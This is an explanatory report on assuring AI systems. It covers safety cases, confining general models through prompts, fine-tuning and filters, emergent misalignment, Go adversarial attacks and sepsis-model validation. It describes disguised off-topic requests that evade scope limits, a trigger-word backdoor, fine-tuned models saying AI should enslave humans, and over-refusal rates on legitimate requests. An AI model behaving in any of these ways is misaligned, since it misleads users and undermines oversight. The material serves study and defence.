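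Safety cases can also become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues cite a warning about this danger from the review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

### Can a general-purpose component meet these demands?

All of these processes begin with a purpose and a set of conditions, and a general-purpose model on its own has neither. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes its risks intractable to assess. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and its *risk* depends on how likely and how severe that harm is. Neither likelihood nor severity can be estimated without knowing how the model will be used. A wrong drug dose from a language model may not matter to a novelist checking a detail, but it could kill a patient if a nurse relies on it.

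Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She proposes that anyone deploying a general-purpose model should define an ODD and assess the risks of each intended use separately. Her version of the ODD includes the field of application, the people involved, how harm could occur, the characteristics of people who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk.

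She also warns against treating an AI component like hardware with a known failure rate. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically because its design is wrong for some situation. A learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This objection applies to narrow models too, since the DLR detector may miss a particular person in dark clothes on dark tarmac every time.

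Khlaaf's main argument is persuasive for harms that depend on use, but her operational design domain is less exact than the ones in aviation. Engineers can divide height into bands, count the bands that contain no data and build a monitor that raises an alarm at 50 metres. "Human health" can't be divided this way, and it isn't obvious what would count as covering it. Her categories help people find hazards, as she intended, but they can't be used to test whether a new request is inside the domain.

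EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs assurance in proportion to the risk. By this reasoning, a general-purpose language model that writes code could avoid most assurance requirements if a separate program proves the code correct. The model would still have to meet them if it advised a pilot during an emergency, because nobody would have time to check the advice.

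Where no such check exists, the data requirements are also an obstacle. EASA expects developers to document the origin and quality of both training and test data. A company that buys access to a commercial language model usually cannot do this, because it doesn't know in detail what the supplier trained the model on. For the hospital's fact extractor, the company could still write requirements, collect doctors' notes, have pharmacists label them and test the model on them. This would give it good evidence about the output but very little about how the model produced it, so the safety argument would have to rely more on tests and monitoring.

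Habli and colleagues think one safety-case structure can still cover both kinds of model. They distinguish *downstream* safety, which concerns an AI system used for a defined purpose in a specific setting, from *upstream* safety, which concerns what a model could do wherever it is deployed. Most safety cases for narrow models are downstream, while most work on safety cases for the most capable general models has been upstream, on questions such as whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or hide its abilities from its developers.

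The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") places an ethics argument above the case for the whole system, so that engineers don't sacrifice privacy or fairness for safety without saying so. The system's case covers its hazards, backups and human oversight. For purpose-specific models, the argument follows the AMLAS pattern. For general-purpose models, a further argument covers particular dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.

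Habli and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that developers have to assess a general-purpose model in its setting. But her approach of assessing one use at a time can miss harmful abilities that the use doesn't need, and theirs covers these. For example, a model that can help somebody attack a computer network keeps that ability when a hospital installs it to read notes, and a risk assessment limited to reading notes could easily leave it out.

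The evidence for the two kinds of model isn't equally good, even when the arguments share a structure. The argument for a purpose-specific model can draw on an established method and a test set that represents one job. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues could point only to preliminary templates and early examples. The hospital would also have to argue that its fact extractor will do its assigned job and nothing else. The DLR team didn't have to argue this about its network, which can only draw boxes around people.

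## Can a general-purpose model be confined to one job?

The hospital's fact extractor may well be a model that can also write poems, give tax advice and suggest diagnoses. To confine it to extraction, the developer has to prevent all of these, including those a user might find helpful. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform meant only to answer questions about the platform's settings and documentation. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms. The framework therefore makes out-of-scope advice an explicit target for testing.

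Developers can try to confine a general-purpose model to one job by instructing it to stay on topic, training it further to refuse other requests, placing a filter around it, or removing the abilities that the job doesn't need.

### Instructions

The easiest way to restrict a model to certain tasks is a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer places before every user's message. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested this at IBM in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, using small models that are now old. In one test, they instructed a model with seven billion parameters to do only six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The model refused 70 per cent of maths and programming requests and 42 per cent of other off-topic requests. It also refused 10 per cent of the requests it should have answered.

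In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on newer models. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, with examples of good refusals. The test has 50 questions that belong to each assistant's job and 3,351 factual exam questions that don't. The researchers also had another language model reword the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job while still asking for the same thing. The table shows some of the results in English.

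| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
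| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best of these models did much better than IBM's, and current ones may do better still. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro answered roughly one in 120 disguised questions and refused roughly one in 19 legitimate ones. A developer can't guess a model's result from its size or family. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the Qwen-3 model with 30 billion parameters refused 93 per cent of the disguised questions, while the one with 32 billion refused 4 per cent.

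Small changes to the prompt can help a lot, but the effect varied by model. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question to go back to the system prompt, Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4 to 85 per cent, and it still accepted 98 per cent of on-topic questions. GPT-5's refusals rose only from 63 to 73 per cent, and a Gemma model began refusing most of the questions it was meant to answer.

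Lei and colleagues also found that one failure can lead to others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6 per cent of plain off-topic questions in a fresh conversation, but only 53 per cent after it had answered one disguised off-topic question. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss this drop.

Instructions can limit what a model does as well as what it talks about, but models don't always follow them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models tasks that they could complete only by crossing a stated limit. The models respected the limit in 34 to 87 per cent of runs.

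How much this matters depends on who supplies the input. Some people will try to get free homework help from a bank's chatbot. The hospital's extractor receives notes from doctors, who have little reason to disguise anything, so its rate on plain off-topic text is probably more relevant than its rate on disguised text.

### Further training

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It changes the model itself, so the developer no longer relies on it to follow an instruction. Yunis and colleagues compared several methods, most of which used about 2,000 examples of requests to accept and 2,000 of requests to refuse. In the test below, the model's job was again the six kinds of language task, and all the examples of requests to refuse were about maths and programming.

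| Method | What the developer does | Acceptable requests refused | Maths and programming refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Gives instructions only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to answer acceptable requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | Shows the model both replies to each request and trains it to prefer the right one | 1% | 100% | 54% |
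| Circuit breakers | Changes the model's internal activity on off-topic requests until its output breaks down | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | Leaves the model alone and trains a small classifier on its internal activity | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked well for getting the model to refuse maths and programming requests. On other off-topic requests, though, the fine-tuned model refused less often than the same model with only a system prompt. It seems to have learned to refuse maths and programming, when the developer wanted it to refuse everything outside the job. The figures varied considerably between kinds of task, but other tests support this reading. When Yunis and colleagues trained the model to refuse examples from more kinds of task, supervised fine-tuning improved and became the best method overall.

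Any list of things to refuse has this weakness. The hospital can list on one page what the extractor should do, but off-topic requests are unlimited, so the examples will always be a sample. Yunis and colleagues advise developers to collect varied examples and start with simple methods. Circuit breakers did better when the examples were all alike, but they were hard to tune, and small changes in training length had large effects.

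Developers can restrict a model to quite a narrow task. Yunis and colleagues trained models to summarise news and refuse other kinds of summary. All the trained methods could do this if the examples to refuse included other summaries. No method came close to stopping every deliberate attempt to get round the restriction, although circuit breakers and probes generally held up best. Circuit breakers changed the model's internal activity throughout a request, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed it at the end, which Yunis and colleagues suggest could explain the difference.

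### Filters around the model

A filter can check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. The strictest filters need no machine learning. The insurer's code discards everything except six folder names, so it will never let a poem through. The hospital could use code to check that the extractor's output is a list in the right format and that every drug on it is in the hospital's catalogue. This works because a list has a fixed form, but a filter for a chatbot's free-form answers has to judge what the text is about.

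Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a request filter that needs no off-topic examples. A separate tool breaks the activity in each layer of a language model into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Shaheen and Mendelson recorded which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next when the model reads on-topic text. The filter flags any request that produces unusual sequences.

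Requests near the topic were much harder to detect than ones far from it. The filter did especially badly with a small model on a data set that divides requests into 150 specific purposes, probably because many of these purposes activate the same features. This is a problem for the clinical platform's assistant. A request for a poem is easy to recognise, but a question about treatment shares much of its vocabulary with the documents the assistant is supposed to explain.

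### A certificate for staying on topic

Shaheen and Mendelson's filter comes with measured error rates but no guarantee, and somebody may find a request that gets past it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, filter answers instead, in a way that gives a mathematical limit for every possible request. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a small *guide model*, G, from scratch on on-topic text only.
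2. The large model, L, receives a request x and proposes an answer y. The answer is N tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word.
3. The system calculates two probabilities. One is L(y|x), the probability that the large model produces this answer to this request. The other is G(y), the probability that the guide model produces the same text. The guide model never receives the request.
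4. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the user gets the answer. The developer chooses k, and a lower k makes the test stricter.
5. Otherwise the system discards the answer and the large model tries again, up to T times. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

Call the complete system M. For every request x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof starts with a single attempt, on which the user receives y only if the large model proposes it and it passes the test. The model proposes y with probability L(y|x), and y passes only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). So the probability of receiving y on one attempt is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and there are at most T attempts.

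The request x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of it can raise the limit. A request that makes the large model very likely to give an off-topic answer also makes that answer fail the test. The answer can pass only if the request makes it so unlikely that the large model will hardly ever propose it.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with these probabilities. The large model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide model gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The large model's probability is therefore twice the guide's for an on-topic token and ten times the guide's for an off-topic one. If k is 2, the test allows a ratio of up to 2², or 4, per token, so on-topic answers pass and off-topic ones fail. For a ten-token off-topic answer and a single attempt, the limit is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

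For an off-topic answer of one token, the limit is 4 × 0.01, or one in 25. In this example, the guarantee is therefore nearly useless for a "yes" or "no", though it is very strong for long answers.

### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide model more than 40 times smaller. They trained the guide model on about 200,000 medical questions with answers, and then on some of the large model's own answers. The off-topic answers came from a general question-answering data set with its medical categories removed.

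The researchers first set k so that the test wrongly rejected 10 per cent of on-topic answers. In all three settings, at least 95 per cent of the off-topic answers then had a limit below one in ten billion. But a guarantee has to hold for the worst off-topic answers, and their limits were much higher. To bring every off-topic answer in the medical test below one in 100,000, the researchers had to let the test reject 15 per cent of on-topic answers when the large model had only one attempt. For the hospital's extractor, that rate would send about one set of notes in seven back to a person.

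Stricter limits block more correct answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the large model alone scored 73.4 per cent. When Emde and colleagues counted a right answer only if the filter would also let it through, the score fell to 66.7 per cent with a limit of one in 100,000, and to 47.7 per cent with a limit of one in ten billion. The guide model can't replace the large model, because it is much worse at answering questions.

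The formula holds for every answer, but it only gives a number for a specific one. Nobody can list all forbidden answers, so Emde and colleagues calculate the limit for each answer in a finite sample and take the highest. A forbidden answer outside the sample could have a higher limit. This is most likely for answers that resemble the guide model's training text, such as advice on treating a dog.

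The certificate also limits the probability of each exact answer, not the total probability of going off topic. For a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate about one off-topic response a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about one in a billion. That is enough for one particular answer, but the same off-topic advice can be worded in a huge number of ways. If there are a billion wordings, each with a limit of one in a billion, the limits add up to one, which guarantees nothing about the total. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the sum over all forbidden answers. The true probability of going off topic may be far smaller than the sum of the limits, but the certificate doesn't show this.

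An answer can also be on topic and wrong. The guide model never receives the request, so it can't detect whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The answer would pass because it is a normal thing to say about tax returns. The guide model also models language too crudely to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" are about equally typical of medical notes, so VALID would probably accept either.

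A safety case could therefore use the certificate as evidence that the system is unlikely to produce particular off-topic text. The hospital would still need to test whether the extractor's lists are correct. It would also need access to the large model's probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

### Training a model for one job

All of these methods leave the large model with most of its other abilities, whereas the runway detector and the person detector never had any others. If developers could build a language model the same way, from data for one job, they wouldn't have to confine it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates whether this is possible.

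The experiment uses an invented task involving strings of zeros and ones. The network has to decide whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Each of the four easy skills uses its own four positions, and the hard skill uses all 16 together. A few extra digits at the start of the string indicate which skill to apply.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of all five skills, and 27 of them learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the hard skill alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. The likely explanation is that a network trained on the mix first learns the four easy skills and then only has to combine their four results, while one trained on the hard skill alone has to discover all 16 positions at once. This fits the theorems on step supervision,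 in which correct intermediate results made some rules much easier to learn.

The experiment shows that a narrow data set can make a narrow skill harder to learn. It doesn't show that a network needs general knowledge, because the broader mix contained only the skills that make up the hard one. A developer who knew which skills these were could include them and still end up with a fairly narrow model. This is harder for the extractor, since nobody has a full list of the skills needed to read a doctor's notes.

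Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that developers can train narrow models for many real tasks using only data from those tasks. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Cutting down a general model

If a skill requires broad training, a developer can start with a general model and try to keep only what the job needs. *Pruning* deletes parts of a network, usually those that matter least for the chosen task, and then trains the remainder a little more. *Distillation* trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs.

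Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. The first was recognising handwritten even digits, starting from a network that could recognise all ten. Each small network had to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed less data than distillation or training from scratch, and it could produce smaller networks. The other methods couldn't consistently reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 units in the network's inner layers.

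The second task was predicting the next token in Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with about one billion parameters, distilled new networks from a model with eight billion, and trained others from scratch. Pruning again needed much less data to reach the same performance at the same network size. They call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size.

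One experiment suggests that unwanted abilities are hard to remove cleanly. Michaud and colleagues deleted parts of some networks at random and the least important parts of others. After some further training, both kinds of network did about equally well on Python. If one group of units handled Python and another handled everything else, deleting the least important parts should have worked much better. The relevant abilities seem to be spread across the network.

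The same thing happened in networks trained on strings of zeros and ones. After the researchers pruned some of these networks as far as they could without losing one hard skill, a little extra training often brought back part of another skill they had meant to remove. How much came back depended heavily on the random starting point. When they trained the network before pruning with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero, they could prune further. In the network they examined closely, the unwanted skill then no longer came back.

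Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned networks for digits and Python programs could still do outside the chosen task. The experiments therefore show how to save computing by making a model smaller without losing a skill. For assurance, the developer also needs evidence that other skills are gone and won't return with a little more training, because a smaller model may still have them.

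### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers usually make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model on examples of one task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that this can change much more than how the model does that task.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that the response didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence. The original GPT-4o gave no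 such answers. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, which is unrelated to the emergent failures that arise between components. It also occurred in open models from Alibaba, including one that had not yet been trained to behave well. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or bad advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent.

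In control experiments, models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, perhaps to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code makes the difference. A model trained to insert flaws into a user's program without mentioning them may become more like a malicious assistant in general.

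The effect can be hard to find. Betley and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the request, so a test without that word would miss the problem. Misalignment was also more common when they asked for answers in a format similar to the training data. For example, models trained on sequences of numbers, many with bad associations, such as 666, gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same layout as the training examples.

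Stopping the training early doesn't look like a solution, because misalignment appeared while the model was still improving at the narrow task. Training on good examples does help. In a study cited by Betley and colleagues, misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code was insecure, and a small amount of later training on good examples reduced it.

### Why does the effect spread?

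Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for causes in the training process, the original model and the data. In most of their combinations of models and data sets, misalignment increased as the model got better at fitting the narrow examples. They tried a range of training schedules on one data set of risky financial advice, but found no version of the model that had learned the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a generally misaligned model more easily than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task.

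Zhang and colleagues also measured the model's internal activity on each test question before the fine-tuning. These measurements predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful the answers would be afterwards, leaving at least half unexplained. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on the test questions in similar directions to its activity on the training questions. So the spread depends partly on how the original model represents each question.

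They also fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too, so fine-tuning may partly undo a model's earlier safety training even when the examples are good.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found more reassuring evidence about training on good data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested them with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different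 ways, which a single score would hide. They consider it still unsettled why the effects of narrow training spread so broadly.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as stable as it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Betley and colleagues themselves warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would cause in practice.

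A hospital that fine-tunes its extractor on carefully checked lists is probably at little risk from this effect. But it can't assume that training on one task has changed only how the model does that task, and a tester who checks only the extractor's lists would miss any other changes. The tester should also ask the model questions outside its job before and after every round of fine-tuning. The code that blocks everything except a correctly formatted list would keep bad advice from reaching the ward, but it wouldn't catch a list that left out an allergy.

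## Do narrow models fail more predictably than general ones?

Emergent misalignment can occur when developers train a general-purpose model further. A model built from scratch for one job has few abilities outside that job to corrupt, but it can still behave in ways its users don't expect within the job, as some well-known narrow models have.

How predictably a narrow model fails depends on what someone wants to forecast: the average error rate, the inputs that will cause errors, or the worst outcome. A narrow model can be predictable in one of these respects but not in another.

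### A Go program with a blind spot

Narrow models can fail badly even at a task that should suit them very well, such as the board game Go, which has exact rules and a limited set of legal moves each turn. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the Go programs that play far better than any human. The program doesn't play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

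In the usual form of the attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's stones. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is and loses the whole ring. Amateur players can easily learn to see the danger.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding hand-made ring positions to the program's training. The original attacker never won against this defence, but when the researchers trained it further, using 8 per cent of the computing that the defence had taken, its win rate went back up to 92 per cent.

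For another defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker against KataGo and then KataGo against the attacker. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but it did much worse against new ones. The last defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

The table gives some of the win rates. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. About 64 search steps are enough for superhuman play.

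| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | New trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
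| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Another new ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched for longer. These programs are now more than two years old, and later versions may resist all of these attacks. Still, the results are strong evidence that a bounded task, an exact specification and excellent average performance do not rule out gross errors.

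Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. If they are right, KataGo's narrow experience contributed to the weakness.

How predictably a narrow model fails depends a lot on whether anyone is looking for such a weakness. KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents stayed predictable because they hardly ever build the ring. A tester could have drawn 3,000 ordinary games at random, seen no such loss, and correctly concluded that these losses were rare in ordinary play. That conclusion stops being useful once somebody can choose the inputs. A fraudster may well look for blind spots in a bank's narrow fraud detector, whereas pedestrians aren't trying to find the blind spots in a car's detector.

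### A sepsis model in different hospitals

A narrow model can also perform worse than expected even when no one is attacking it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a simple one, a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a risk score.

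Researchers often judge such models by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an outside test at the University of Michigan's hospital that found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across several outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

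One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions to make its predictions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor thought.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study.

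| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the first, which had an AUROC of between 0.65 and 0.84 when it ran silently on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right or even too low. But anyone relying on them would have expected the model to do almost equally well everywhere, and the real spread was about three times as wide.

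Some of this spread probably comes from differences between the patients. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, and it is presumably fairly easy to rule out sepsis for most of those patients. A hospital still has to know which figure applies to it. Michigan needs an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of cases, so the model would catch fewer there if Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37.

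The last row of the table also affects the model's measured performance. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, and the model caught 60 per cent of the rest. If the excluded patients count as missed, it caught about 42 per cent of all cases.

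The model did the same job at all four sites, but the operational profile differed. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

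Even a good local test may not identify which of several models will do best when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the test data. Which one the developer gets can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

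Suppose a company trains ten runway detectors on the same images, changing only the random numbers used in training, and all ten find 99 per cent of the runways in its test set. Some may have learned to rely on the painted markings and others on the contrast between tarmac and grass. If every test image has both clues, the test can't show which one each detector uses, but the detectors might perform differently after a snowfall.

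D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more when the researchers pixelated the photographs or changed the contrast. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease also differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

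The models in that paper are old, but its argument applies whenever developers retrain a model. For example, a bleeding detector retrained under one of the FDA's change control plans could pass its fixed test and still do worse on images from a scanner the test set doesn't cover. So evidence about one version doesn't fully carry over to the next, even if the job, the data and the design stay the same.

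Underspecification also affects general-purpose models, but developers of a narrow model can more easily list the changes in conditions that matter, such as snow or a new camera, and test each version of the model under them.

### Which questions will a language model get wrong?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that can do hard tasks are also reliable at easy ones, as people often expect. It covered 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text editing, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The study rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it, and put each question to the models in 15 wordings.

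The models failed more often on questions that people find hard, so human judgement of difficulty partly predicts where errors will occur. But there was almost no level of difficulty, however low, at which the models were reliable. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60 per cent right even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

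The newer models also declined to answer much less often. Early models often produced output that was obviously not an answer. Later ones gave more right answers, but also more wrong answers that looked plausible, and they didn't reliably decline more often as the questions got harder. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only areas where the models rarely erred and people usually caught the errors.

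These error rates are out of date. None of the models used long step-by-step reasoning or outside tools, and current models are far better at all five tasks. But a higher average score still doesn't by itself mean there is a range of questions on which the model never fails.

Researchers have since found a better way to predict errors than human difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also with Zhou as lead author, rates every question on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and working out what other people believe. A language model assigns the ratings, which run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and a question demands 4, it will probably fail, and the ratings show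 which ability was too low.

The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a simple predictor to estimate from the ratings whether the model would answer a given question correctly. AUROC can also measure how well the predictor works. Here it is the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong.

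| Questions used to test the predictor | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks missing from the predictor's training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks missing from its training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The predictor is well calibrated and good enough to decide which questions to send to a person or a stronger model, but it can't guarantee that the rest are safe. On an unfamiliar benchmark, about a quarter of the time, it rates a question the model gets wrong as more likely to be answered correctly than one the model gets right.

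More capable models were often easier to predict. On familiar tasks, the figure was 0.88 for GPT-4o but 0.77 for Davinci-002, an older model that got 16 per cent of the questions right. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figure fell most for the models with step-by-step reasoning, by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers think this is mainly because the benchmarks contained too few questions that were hard enough for these models. The study counts against the idea that a model's errors get harder to forecast as its abilities grow. But none of the 15 models was narrow, so it doesn't show that broad training makes a model more predictable.

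### Models that guess and models that abstain

A user doesn't need to predict an error if the model admits that it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often they do this. Its test began as a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew from academic and industry sources. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as

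wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

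The formula leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
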